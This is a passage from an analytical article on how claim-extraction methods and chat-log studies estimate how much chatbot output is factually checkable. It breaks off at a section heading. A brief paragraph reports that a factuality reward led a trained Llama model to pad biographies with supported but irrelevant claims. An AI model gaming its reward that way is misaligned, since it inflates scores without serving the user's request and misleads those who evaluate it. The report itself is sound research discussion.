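VeriScore's recall was 67.8% and its precision 98.2%. Out of every 100 sentences, 63 were factual, and VeriScore correctly flagged 67.8% of those, or 42.7. Dividing by 0.982 to include its few false alarms gives a total of 43.5 flagged sentences. The figures in the right-hand column below are derived in the same way for all six methods, not measured.

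| Method | Reported share of all 6,490 sentences | Derived share of 5,900 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 40% | 43% |
| Claimify | 58% | 63% |
| AFaCTA | 71% | 75% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 72% | 77% |
| SAFE | 99% | 97% |
| DnD | 97% | 99% |

The columns differ because Metropolitansky and Larson calculated precision and recall after removing about 9% of the sentences, including fragments, lists of references, and sentences that Claimify had classified as too ambiguous. The range is similar in both columns, and the measured verifiable share of these answers could be anywhere from about 40% to 99%, depending on the extractor.

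The top of that range isn't a credible estimate, because SAFE and DnD have no instructions for sentences without a factual claim. The other four methods are designed to identify verifiable content, but their derived figures still range from 43% to 77%.

Claimify's total matches the human figure partly because its errors cancel out. In 100 sentences, it would miss about four factual ones and wrongly flag about four others as factual. So a method can give the right percentage while choosing some of the wrong sentences, which matters if the claims will then be checked.

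The results also depend on which language model the method uses. VeriScore scored 62.5 out of 100 with GPT-4o, 74.8 with Mistral Large and 76.6 with DeepSeek-V3, all models from 2024, for capturing verifiable details and leaving out the rest. Its low share in the table may therefore be due as much to GPT-4o as to VeriScore's instructions, and newer models could give different results.

Padding can also raise the number of verifiable claims in an answer. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that VeriScore credits a supported claim even if it has nothing to do with the question. They tested several ways of training a small Llama model to be more factual. One method's reward includes the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 8/11, or 0.73, on this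 part of the reward, while one with 32 out of 40 scores 32/41, or 0.78, although both are 80% accurate. Of the biographies produced with this method, 36% contained supported claims irrelevant to the request.

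## How do claim size and added context change the measured share?

The checkable share of a text can vary widely with how finely the text is split into claims. A sentence full of names and dates may split into six small claims that a lookup could settle, while an opinion next to it usually remains a single claim. The context added to each claim also affects the share, because it changes what a checker has to find.

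### Where splitting stops

Many methods follow FActScore in aiming for "atomic" claims. Metropolitansky and Larson left atomicity out of their tests of extraction methods, partly because they saw no clear point to stop splitting. Their example is the sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which contains one claim about each state. It could be split further into "California has implemented a ban", "California exists" and "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban". Each of these follows from the sentence and could be checked with a lookup, so each further split adds to the number of checkable claims.

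Some researchers decide by convention when to stop splitting claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses the philosopher Bertrand Russell's definition of an atomic fact as a property of an individual or a relation between individuals. It doesn't count existence as a property, which rules out "California exists". *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses grammar instead. Its program parses each claim and flags it for further splitting if it joins two clauses that each have their own subject and verb, or if it contains certain kinds of subordinate clause. It doesn't flag a claim just for listing several nouns. The plastic bag sentence would therefore count as one claim under the grammar rule and at least two under Russell's. The grammar rule is easier to apply consistently, although the parser had a false-positive rate of 4% in a hand-checked sample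 of 200 claims.

Different splitting methods produce very different counts. Wanner and colleagues compared six of them on the same biographies, which 12 language models had written about 500 people. They counted only claims that the source sentence supported, so invented content couldn't raise a method's count. The averages ranged from 20.0 claims per biography to 42.3 for the method based on Russell. FActScore's method averaged about 32.

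### Four counts from the same sentences

The spread is wider among the four methods that Metropolitansky and Larson used to extract claims from Copilot answers. The second column below gives the number of claims in their entailment test.

| Method | Claims tested | Sentences that yielded a claim | Average claims from each of those sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 40.4% | 2.85 |
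| Claimify | 12,406 | 58.3% | 3.31 |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 98.7% | 3.78 |
| DnD | 27,717 | 96.5% | 4.64 |

All four methods received the same sentences, but they didn't draw claims from the same ones, so the totals reflect more than how finely each method splits. DnD produced 3.7 times as many claims as VeriScore. It took claims from about 2.4 times as many sentences, and about 1.6 times as many from each. Even the second ratio isn't a pure measure of splitting, because DnD's average includes sentences that VeriScore skipped. (The test left out about 4% of all extracted claims, mostly fragments and claims drawn from headings, reference entries and the like. The last two columns include them.)

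Many of the extra claims repeat one another. Song and colleagues' raters complained about four overlapping SAFE claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. A register of museums could settle the first two, but the other two are opinions. The checkable share is therefore 50% for all four claims and 0% for the last claim alone, even though the last claim implies the other three.

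Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, proposes a measure that would expose this kind of repetition. It puts two claims in the same group if either implies the other, then calculates

diversity = −Σ P × log P

where P is the fraction of the claims in each group. Four unrelated claims score log 4, or about 1.39. The four Longwood House claims fall into one group and score 0. A language model decides which claims imply which, and the measure needs companions, because a text that nobody has split at all also scores 0. Huang pairs it with tests of whether the claims cover the whole text and whether the text supports each one.

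Human raters have noticed the repetition too. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), annotators who didn't know which method had produced each list gave FActScore's claims a uniqueness score near zero. The lists included trivial claims such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

Repetition doesn't always distort a percentage. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) filtered repetitive and uninformative claims out of a set of model-written biographies. The average fell from 43 claims per biography to 24, but the share that a model judged to be supported by the reference source fell only from 33.0% to 32.3%, presumably because the filter removed supported and unsupported claims in similar proportions.

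### One passage, two shares

Checkable claims probably do collect on one side, because dates, places and names are easy to separate and judgements are not. Consider an invented passage:

"The engineer Ines Falk, born in Graz in 1961, won the Calder Prize in 1998 for a water filter. The prize made her reputation. Her later designs were less original."

Suppose a biographical register gives Falk's profession, birthplace and year of birth, and the prize's website lists every winner with the year and the reason for the award.

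| Sentence | Coarse split | Fine split | Mechanical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The whole sentence | Falk is an engineer. | Lookup |
| | | Falk was born in Graz. | Lookup |
| | | Falk was born in 1961. | Lookup |
| | | Falk won the Calder Prize. | Lookup |
| | | Falk won it in 1998. | Lookup |
| | | Falk won it for a water filter. | Lookup |
| Second | The whole sentence | The prize made Falk's reputation. | None |
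| Third | The whole sentence | Falk's later designs were less original. | None |

The coarse split gives one checkable claim in three, or 33%. The fine split gives six in eight, or 75%. If the splitter also listed "Falk is a person" and "1998 is a year", the share would reach 80%. If someone treated the passage as a single claim, the share would be 0%.

A formula shows where the difference comes from. Let a coarse list contain c checkable claims and u uncheckable ones, and suppose that each checkable claim splits into a pieces and each uncheckable one into b pieces. Then

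share after splitting = (c × a) ÷ (c × a + u × b)

If one checkable sentence splits into six claims and two uncheckable sentences yield one claim each, the checkable share rises from 1/3 to 6/8. The share would stay the same if both kinds of sentence yielded the same number of claims on average. Splitting can also lower the share. A restaurant review with one sentence giving the opening year and another listing five opinions would go from 50% to 17%, because only one of its six claims is checkable.

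### Connections that disappear

Splitting a sentence into smaller claims can also raise the share by leaving out the part that is hardest to check. For example, the claim that Chuck Norris's karate victory "solidified" his reputation can't be checked mechanically as a whole. If it is split into one claim that he won and another that he had the reputation, a lookup in the championship results could settle the first, and the share rises from 0% to 50%. But this split omits the claim that the victory solidified his reputation. Including that as a third claim would lower the share to 33%.

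Even a model that compares the claims with the source can miss such a loss. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a source statement that music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals such as dopamine. The extracted claims included "Music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals" and "Dopamine is a brain chemical". GPT-4o wrongly judged that together they covered the statement, although neither connects music with dopamine. Both could pass a check even if music had no effect on dopamine.

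This problem affects biographies less than explanations. Song and colleagues found that claims extracted from biographies with FActScore averaged 7 words, while the claims that GPT-4 extracted from its own explanations for lay readers averaged 12. Some of the longer claims can't be split. One example is the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct instead of political disagreements. Splitting it would lose the connection between the event and the precedent, which is most of its content.

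Evidence for connections between facts is also hard to find. Song and colleagues searched for support for the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era. Even with separate records about the tigers and the era, someone would still have to work out whether the dates fit.

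### Too little context and too much

A claim may change meaning when it is taken out of its text. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles, in which the host's free-market views clash with John Smith's support for government regulations. An extractor might shorten this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A search could then find evidence that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare, and a fact-checker would mark the claim false, although the evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence.

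The shortened claim looks complete, so a reader might not notice the gap. Two of the researchers on Bouchard and colleagues' study reviewed 410 extracted claims by hand and found only 13 (3.2%) that a reader couldn't interpret without the surrounding text. A review of this kind could easily pass the claim about Smith. It could also reject harmless claims, such as Metropolitansky and Larson's example that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount. The claim doesn't name the court, but only one court fits.

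Adding context can also make a check misleading. In an example from *DnDScore*, the short claim "He was a director" becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". The new version identifies the person, but the decade and the influence now have to be checked too, and a mistake in either would make a correct claim about Tarantino's profession look false. The model that extracts the claims may also add facts that the text never stated. Claimify's testers found a claim about "NASA's Curiosity rover" in which the model had added NASA from outside the text. NASA does operate Curiosity, but checking that detail would test the model's addition, not the answer's accuracy.

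In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) want each claim to identify its subject without help from the surrounding text, but with as little added information as possible. Among the rewrites that identify the right subject, they define the minimal one as the one that the most documents would support. To identify an athlete called Jason Martin, "rugby player" is better than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys", because more documents about him will mention that he played rugby.

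Their first experiment measured how often added context makes a correct claim look unsupported. They took 812 claims from ChatGPT answers and had GPT-4 Turbo add context, using either SAFE's instructions or a looser prompt. When a rewritten claim contained more than one fact, they generated an article that supported the main fact but left out one of the others, then checked whether the verdict changed from supported to unsupported. They reviewed those cases by hand and concluded that the rewrite had added too much in 1.7% of all claims with SAFE's instructions and 9.6% with the looser prompt. Some of the other additions changed the verdict but were necessary, such as "In the US" before a claim that all taxes are due by April 15.

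The second experiment tested the opposite risk, using 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A small model compared each claim with documents about all the people of that name. A verdict counted as correct only if it agreed with the human label and relied on evidence about the right person.

| Version of the claim | Correct verdicts | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
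| No added context | 68.7% | 7.6 |
| SAFE's instructions | 73.4% | 9.9 |
| Molecular Facts | 74.7% | 15.0 |
| Looser prompt | 76.2% | 15.6 |

Context helped in every version, though the best result required claims twice as long. Molecular Facts didn't have the highest accuracy. The evidence for it is a hand review of 25 claims per method, in which 13 of its claims were clear without extra detail, compared with 6 for SAFE's instructions and 4 for the looser prompt. Metropolitansky and Larson object that the method forces a model to resolve every ambiguity from its own memory, which may introduce errors. These results come from names chosen because they were confusing, so context would probably matter less in ordinary text.

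Adding context to claims can greatly change the share judged supported. In the *DnDScore* experiments, Wanner and colleagues kept the biographies fixed and varied the processing. The judge model labeled 33% of the claims supported without added context and 46% when context was added to the same claims. The share reached 62% when a model added context before splitting the text into claims and the judge model received each claim with its full sentence. Some of the increase is legitimate, because "He was a director" is hard to confirm without a name. Some may come from counting the same context several times, a risk that Wanner and colleagues point out. The comparison doesn't establish which figure is the most accurate.

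### Comparing verdicts with and without context

Metropolitansky and Larson tested whether more context would change a claim's verdict, rather than asking people whether the claim had enough context. GPT-4o first wrote a second version of each claim, with as much context as the question and answer supplied. For the claim about Smith, this version would mention the podcast and its topic. The system then searched the web separately for each version, and GPT-4o judged whether the results supported it. If the original claim had support, GPT-4o also judged whether the same evidence supported the fuller version.

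The table shows the results with Google Search.

| Outcome | Claimify | VeriScore | DnD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context was missing | 16.3% | 13.2% | 12.9% | 10.4% |
| Both versions had support, and the original's evidence also fitted the fuller version | 47.6% | 50.0% | 48.2% | 51.2% |
| Only the original's search found support, but its evidence fitted both versions | 5.8% | 5.3% | 6.2% | 5.9% |
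| Neither version had support | 10.8% | 9.8% | 11.2% | 10.7% |
| **Acceptable in total** | **80.6%** | **78.3%** | **78.4%** | **78.2%** |
| Both had support, but the original's evidence didn't fit the fuller version | 7.9% | 9.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| The verdicts differed, and the original's evidence didn't fit the fuller version | 11.5% | 11.9% | 13.0% | 12.5% |

With Bing, the acceptable totals ranged from 78.6% to 80.5%, so the overall range was 78% to 81%. Claimify's lead is small, and with Bing its difference from VeriScore wasn't statistically significant. Removing the stage that resolves ambiguous references didn't significantly change Claimify's result either. Missing context seems to affect all four methods.

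The second-to-last row covers cases where the verdict is right but based on the wrong evidence. In Metropolitansky and Larson's example, a sentence describes Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, and an extractor shortens it to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search for the shortened version might find a building architect called John Miller, while the fuller version would lead to Stephen Miller, Trump's adviser. Both versions would be supported, but by evidence about different men.

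About a tenth of the claims had no support in either version but counted as acceptable because the two verdicts agreed, so an acceptable result doesn't mean that a claim is checkable. The test also excluded claims that had failed the entailment test, which makes the totals look better than they would for everything the methods extracted. A model gave all the verdicts, but the problem in the last row, which affected about one claim in eight, could also arise in database lookups, since a program that searches without the right year or place may return the wrong entry.

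### Scoring the parts of a claim

If context makes claims longer, one mistake can cause more correct material to be marked wrong. Several benchmarks from 2026 address this by giving partial credit. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) scores a partly supported claim at 0.5. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives half credit for a correct but imprecise answer, such as one that names the right genus but not the species. In both cases a model assigns the credit, and readers can't tell from the score alone which part fell short.

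*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) splits each claim into a basic statement, with a subject, a relation and an object, and separate "qualifiers" for any conditions. For example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments" becomes three units: the statement that France has a population of 64.5 million, a qualifier for the year and another for the exclusion. If only the year were wrong, TriQua would score the sentence two out of three, while VeriScore would score it zero because it would extract the sentence as one claim. TriQua has a model judge the whole claim and copy out the faulty words, then uses a text search to find the units that contain them.

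This keeps a number linked to its conditions during the check, which splitting them into separate sentences would not. The scoring is less convincing, because a population figure without a date is neither true nor false, so it's unclear what credit for the basic statement measures when the date is wrong. Counting three units would also give triple weight in a checkable share to a statement that a single lookup could settle.

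Liu and colleagues compared the scores with human scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies, using five models to run the method. TriQua's average error was 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points, compared with 8.7 to 9.0 for VeriScore. When they scored each claim as a whole instead of by its parts, the error rose to 9.2 to 10.1 points. The advantage is consistent but small, and the human scores came from counting atomic facts, which favours a method that also counts small units. Biographies also suit the approach because they consist largely of simple relations between people, places and dates.

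The choice of unit still matters a great deal with 2026 models. Liu and colleagues used one of them, Qwen3.5, to extract claims from 200 older GPT-4 answers on varied topics. VeriScore's method produced 10,686 claims and TriQua's produced 10,032, but TriQua's claims contained 15,216 units, including repeats. A third method, which allows only basic statements without qualifiers, produced 5,198 claims.

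Splitting short claims may not help. When Liu and colleagues supplied the evidence along with each claim, Qwen3.5 scored slightly higher judging the claim whole (an F1 of 86.2 out of 100) than judging TriQua's parts (85.9). The gap was wider for a smaller version of the model, which scored 87.6 on whole claims and 83.5 on parts. One mistaken verdict on a part was enough to reject an otherwise good claim.

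### Reporting a share that others can compare

No single claim size suits every purpose, but researchers could make their figures much easier to compare by following a few rules.

1. Publish the list of claims, and name the splitting method and the model that ran it. Give the share of sentences that yielded a claim and the average number of claims from each, since a total alone hides the difference between selecting more sentences and splitting them more finely.

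2. Report the share of sentences as well as the share of claims, and count a sentence only if every claim in it has a check. This figure depends less on a model's choices. A share weighted by words would be steadier still. In the passage about Ines Falk, the checkable sentence has 19 of the 30 words, or 63%, whether it counts as one claim or six. Length is a poor guide to importance, though, so this figure should accompany the others and not replace them.

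3. Merge near-duplicates, state the rule for doing so, and give the share before and after. Tran and colleagues convert claims into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and treat two claims as duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, has a related rule for errors: if several false claims share the same root error, the agent loses points only once.

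4. List a connection such as "because" or "solidified" as a claim of its own. If it has no mechanical check, it still belongs in the total.

5. Mark any context that the extractor added, and report how many verdicts change without it. Count a partly checkable claim separately instead of rounding it up or down.

6. State how much of the source each check compares with the claim. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, had four models cite passages from long documents divided into blocks of 1 to 32 sentences. Among statements that cited similar amounts of text, citation quality was lowest with very small blocks and usually peaked at four or eight sentences. The block size could even reverse a ranking. For statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.54 with two-sentence blocks, ahead of a 70-billion-parameter version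 at 0.40. With four-sentence blocks, the larger model came out ahead.

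## How many real conversations contain claims that need checking?

Researchers chose many of the prompts behind the figures so far, often because the prompts called for facts. Logs of real conversations are less selective. The main study of such a log estimates that between 18% and 76% of ordinary ChatGPT conversations contain at least one claim worth checking. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how a model extracts the claims and who decides which are worth checking.

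### A count from 3,000 conversations

Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025), in *WILDCLAIMS*, used WildChat, a log of more than a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access. They kept only the English conversations and removed the fifth or so that were about mathematics or coding, because checking those requires other tools. They then randomly sampled 3,000 conversations, which contained 7,587 replies averaging 219 words.

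Two extractors, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, listed the claims in every reply. VeriScore tries to keep only verifiable claims, while a method by Huo and colleagues asks a model for factual claims that make sense on their own. The study's total of 121,905 claims combines both lists, so it counts much of the same content twice.

Joko and colleagues call a claim check-worthy if someone needs to verify it against an outside source. "Water is wet" is factual but not check-worthy. Two of the researchers labelled 100 claims extracted by Huo's method and 100 extracted by VeriScore, each from a different conversation, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 40% of the claims from Huo's method and 64% of those from VeriScore to be check-worthy. For the full lists, they had GPT-4.1 classify each claim using two published methods, one from research on presidential debates.

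| | Huo's method | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | 31,108 | 90,797 |
| Conversations with any claim | 45.1% | 79.0% |
| Conversations with a check-worthy claim, conservative estimate | 18% | 51% |
| The same, if both classifiers must flag the claim | 31.7% | 64.0% |
| The same, if either classifier is enough | 41.3% | 76.4% |

The choice of extractor affects the figures more than the choice of classifier. VeriScore gives the higher figures even though its instructions exclude more kinds of content. Joko and colleagues conclude that Huo's method misses many claims.

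These percentages exclude conversations about mathematics and coding. The top estimate of 76% would become 61% of all English conversations if none of the excluded ones contained a check-worthy claim, and 81% if all of them did.

### Testing the conservative estimates

The conservative estimates come from a single multiplication:

share of conversations with any claim × share of claims that are check-worthy

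For Huo's method, 45.1% × 40% gives 18%. For VeriScore, 79.0% × 64% gives 51%.

This treats each conversation as if it contained no more than one claim. But conversations with any claims averaged 23 claims with Huo's method and 38 with VeriScore, and one check-worthy claim is enough for a conversation to count. The true share should therefore be higher, as Joko and colleagues point out.

The multiplication gives a minimum only if the labelled claims represent all conversations equally. Suppose 10 conversations contain 91 check-worthy claims each, and another 90 contain one trivial claim each. A random sample of claims would give a "minimum" of about 91%, because 91% of the claims are check-worthy, but only 10% of the conversations contain a check-worthy claim.

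The published results suggest that the VeriScore sample avoided this problem. At least one classifier flagged 92% of all VeriScore claims, but its precision and recall imply that it flagged only 78 of the 100 claims in the labelled sample. The sample therefore seems to give less weight to conversations with many claims, which makes 51% more believable as a minimum.

Each sample has only 100 claims, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 14% to 22% for Huo's method and 43% to 58% for VeriScore.

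By contrast, the 76% estimate could be too high, because one false alarm can be enough to include a conversation. In the labelled sample, people agreed with the flag on 77% of the VeriScore claims that either classifier had flagged. But the conversations counted in the 76% averaged 36 flagged claims each, so false alarms probably affect the result mainly in short conversations.

### Claims that nobody asked for

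Only 33.5% of the users' messages in the sample were requests for information, but replies to many other kinds of request also contained check-worthy claims. When a claim counted as check-worthy if either classifier flagged it, 41% of creative-writing utterances contained one with Huo's method and 58% with VeriScore.

In one conversation, a user asked for a "fake lawsuit" for two dollars over being punched by a man in an Ontario park. ChatGPT wrote a court document that began proceedings under the "Torture Act, RSO 1990, c T.21", which does not exist. The claimant and defendant had placeholder names that needed no checking, but the citation looked like one for a real Ontario statute, and a search of the province's statutes could show that the law doesn't exist.

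Whether anyone needed to run that lookup depends on what the user wanted. The same document citing an invented law does no harm as a joke, but it could embarrass someone who used it as a model for a real claim.

Other examples from the study would need different checks. One user asked for help with a profile on Upwork, a site for freelancers. The rewritten profile described what several sales programs could do, which their documentation might confirm. It also said that the user had a "solid understanding" of some of them, which the documentation couldn't confirm. When another user imagined English knights visiting Japan in the 14th century, ChatGPT's reply presented Bushido, the samurai code of honour, as already established. This claim is worth checking, but a historian would probably have to interpret the evidence.

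### How many requests have verifiable answers?

While building their FactBench test, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues examined users' opening prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of a million conversations with 25 models on a public website. They used a Llama model to classify the prompts by whether a web search could verify the answer, and it classed 45.8% as verifiable.

That percentage excludes a large part of the log. The researchers began with 516,771 distinct English prompts of at least 32 characters. Removing anonymised prompts and duplicates left 294,333. They then grouped these by topic and discarded the 142,702 (48.5%) that didn't fit any group, to remove very specific requests. They classified the remaining 151,631.

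About 69,000 of the prompts were therefore verifiable. The share for all 294,333 prompts is somewhere between 24%, if none of the discarded outliers were verifiable, and 72%, if all of them were. Very specific requests may well differ from common ones, so 45.8% isn't a safe estimate for the whole log.

The requests classified as factual are also not the same as those that can be checked mechanically. The instructions classify a request for a blog post about George Washington as factual, although such a post could contain plenty of opinion. They exclude an arithmetic problem about the number of suits in a factory and a request for code to find prime numbers, even though an execution check could help settle both.

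More importantly, the model classified the prompts, not the replies. A request for a fake lawsuit would probably have counted as unverifiable, even if the reply cited laws that could be checked. The 45.8% is therefore more comparable to the 33.5% of WildChat messages in which users sought information than to the 76% of conversations with a check-worthy claim.

### One claim is enough to count

A conversation counts the same in these percentages whether it contains one check-worthy claim or 50, so a percentage can be high even when very little of the material is check-worthy. For example, the short stories in Song and colleagues' tests averaged about one verifiable claim each, and a whole story would count if that claim were check-worthy.

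The chance that a conversation counts also rises with its length. If each claim has the same independent probability p of being check-worthy, then a conversation with n claims contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim has a 5% chance (p) of needing checking and a conversation contains 38 claims (n), the VeriScore average for conversations with claims, then the chance that the conversation contains at least one claim that needs checking is 86%. This calculation treats claims as independent, which they aren't, since some conversations are much more factual than others. But it shows how most conversations could contain a claim that needs checking even if only 5% of claims do.

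Errors also seem more common when they are counted over a larger unit. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) describes a set of 400 real dialogues, each with two questions and two replies. Errors appeared in 31.4% of the question-and-reply pairs but in 40.8% of the dialogues. These percentages describe a benchmark and may not hold for chat in general.

The number of claims per conversation gives a better idea of how much work checking takes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, examined 50 real conversations by hand and allowed up to 30 minutes to verify each claim. Joko and colleagues' highest estimate is an average of 28 check-worthy claims per conversation. At 30 minutes each, checking them all could take a person up to 14 hours.

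Even that number doesn't show how much of the checking a program could do. A dictionary or database could confirm many trivial facts that nobody needs to check, while the claim about Bushido needs checking but has no obvious mechanical check.

### Deciding what is worth checking

People disagree about which claims deserve a check. Joko and colleagues measured agreement between their two labellers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.67 for the claims from Huo's method and 0.58 for those from VeriScore. The published percentages imply that the labellers disagreed on about 16 and 20 of the 100 claims, respectively.

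These disagreements affect the estimates. For VeriScore, both labellers considered about 51 of the 100 claims check-worthy, and at least one considered about 71 check-worthy. Using those figures instead of the agreed 64 would change the conservative estimate from 51% to 40% or 56%. For Huo's method, the equivalent range is 15% to 23%.

Both labellers co-wrote the study and worked from the same short definition, so people with different backgrounds might disagree more. The classifiers don't solve this problem, because even the most reliable option, accepting a flag from either classifier, reached a kappa of only about 0.5 with the human labels.

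Part of the difficulty is that the idea of a check-worthy claim comes from journalism, where fact-checkers have to choose which public statements to check. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), a study of hate speech, counts a claim as check-worthy only if it is verifiable and either could affect the public or is of interest to it. *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2026) instructs a model to rank high-stakes claims about society at the top and personal stories and logistics near the bottom.

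Those priorities make sense for a newsroom but often not for a private conversation. A claim about the exit fee in one household's electricity contract doesn't interest the public, but it may be the one the user most needs to check. What needs checking also depends on what the user already knows and plans to do. Chat logs rarely record either, and mechanically checking whether the fee is correct doesn't show whether the user needed it checked.

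### Counts from newer chatbots

Both logs mainly record chatbots from 2023 and 2024, and there appears to be no equivalent count for a random sample of conversations with 2026 models. OpenAI has published some related figures for more recent ones. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a model with web access extracted and graded claims from replies to prompts representative of real ChatGPT use. The accompanying chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives the average number of correct claims per reply:

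| Model | Correct claims per reply | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 7.2 | 4.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 7.7 | 12.7% |
| gpt-5-main | 5.9 | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 6.8 | 12.9% |

Adding the incorrect claims gives roughly 6.5 to 9 claims per reply. That falls between the averages that Joko and colleagues found with Huo's method (4.1) and VeriScore (12.0), although the extraction methods differ too much for a close comparison. An average also doesn't show how many replies contained no claims. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* comes closer to answering that by noting that most responses contain many claims.

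The number of claims that need checking may still be rising. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 tends to make more factual claims per response than GPT-5.4. OpenAI tested the models on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, which aren't typical. Individual claims from GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to the larger number of claims, since each one is another chance to make a mistake.

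*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a much higher share from a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a GPT-5.6 model. An automated extractor found fact-checkable claims in 96.5% of the conversations, with a median of seven each. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence, so these figures don't measure natural use.

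The chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 for earlier models in a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues that used the same persuasion prompt and extraction procedure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr consider the newer model the most obvious explanation for the increase, but they used only some of the earlier study's policy issues and didn't rerun the older models.

Longer replies could have a similar effect in everyday use. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) covers 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbot services shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025. The replies averaged 1,115 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 520 in WildChat, and the conversations had more turns. People may be more likely to share long or impressive conversations, so the difference could overstate how much replies have lengthened. But if ordinary replies have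 also become longer, a new count would probably find at least one check-worthy claim in more conversations, even if such claims made up no more of the text than before.

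## What does the mix of real tasks imply for each kind of check?

The check that could settle a claim depends largely on the task. For example, a computer can run a program that an assistant has repaired, but not most of a workout plan. AI companies publish statistics on the tasks people bring to their products, drawn from far more conversations than the public logs contain. The companies count topics and outputs rather than claims, so estimating the checkable share of claims requires assumptions about what the replies contain. Under one plausible set of assumptions, the mix of ChatGPT messages in July 2025 gives a share between 12% and 52%.

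### What people and organisations ask for

The most useful breakdown for this purpose comes from Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans. A model then put each message into one of 24 categories, which form seven groups. In July 2025 the largest groups were:

- Practical Guidance, which covers how-to advice, tutoring, creative ideas, and health and fitness: about 29%
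- Writing, which covers drafting, editing, translation, summaries and fiction: 24%
- Seeking Information, which covers facts, products and recipes: 24%
- Multimedia, mostly making and analysing images: just over 7%
- Technical Help, which covers programming, calculation and data analysis: about 5%

The remaining 11% or so were greetings, role play, personal reflection and messages that fitted nowhere else.

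Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, sorted 8.7 million ChatGPT Enterprise messages from staff at 973 organisations into 60 tasks. Each message counts under one task, so the tasks' shares of messages add up to 100%. Their shares of weekly users add up to more, because someone who drafts a memo and debugs a script in the same week counts under both tasks. More than half of weekly users did documentation or technical writing, and nearly half did technical digital work. Legal, tax and market-research tasks also had many users but relatively few messages.

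Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the complete chat histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations. They gave each conversation one of OpenAI's 24 categories and found a mix close to the global one, with slightly more writing and information-seeking and less technical help. When they grouped similar conversations without using those categories, they found large differences between countries. Health and wellness made up 17.3% of Brazilian conversations and 10.1% of Indian ones, and translation between Urdu and English was the largest single topic in Pakistan. The volunteers came from a site for paid online piecework, so they don't represent their countries.

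In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by main output instead of topic. The conversations came from its Claude chatbot and Cowork, a related product for longer tasks. Explanations were the main output in 17% of conversations, documents and reports in 15%, and guidance in 11%. Code and other technical work accounted for about a sixth.

Outsiders can't check company figures like these against the conversations behind them. MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, a project that tries to fill that gap by pooling seven existing datasets of conversations users had agreed to share. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, applied the Observatory's taxonomy to three older chat logs, including WildChat. They labelled each conversation separately for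 the user's goal, the topic, and how later messages related to earlier ones. The same conversation can count under both "content generation" and "technology", so shares from different sets of labels can't be added together.

The differences in counting make the headline percentages hard to compare:

| Source | Unit | Can categories overlap? | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues | Messages, one per conversation | No | May 2024 to July 2025 |
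| Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues | Messages | No | October 2025 to March 2026 |
| The same | Weekly users | Yes | The same |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Conversations | No | December 2022 to February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Conversations, by main output | No | Spring 2026 |
| Suh and Chang | Conversations | Yes, between sets of labels | Mainly 2023 and 2024 |

A task's weight in the mix can depend heavily on the unit counted. Anthropic found that a blog post took a median of 13 exchanges in chat and Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent. Counting messages would therefore give a post written in chat or Cowork about 13 times the weight of one written in Claude Code, even if both made the same claims.

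### From a task to a check

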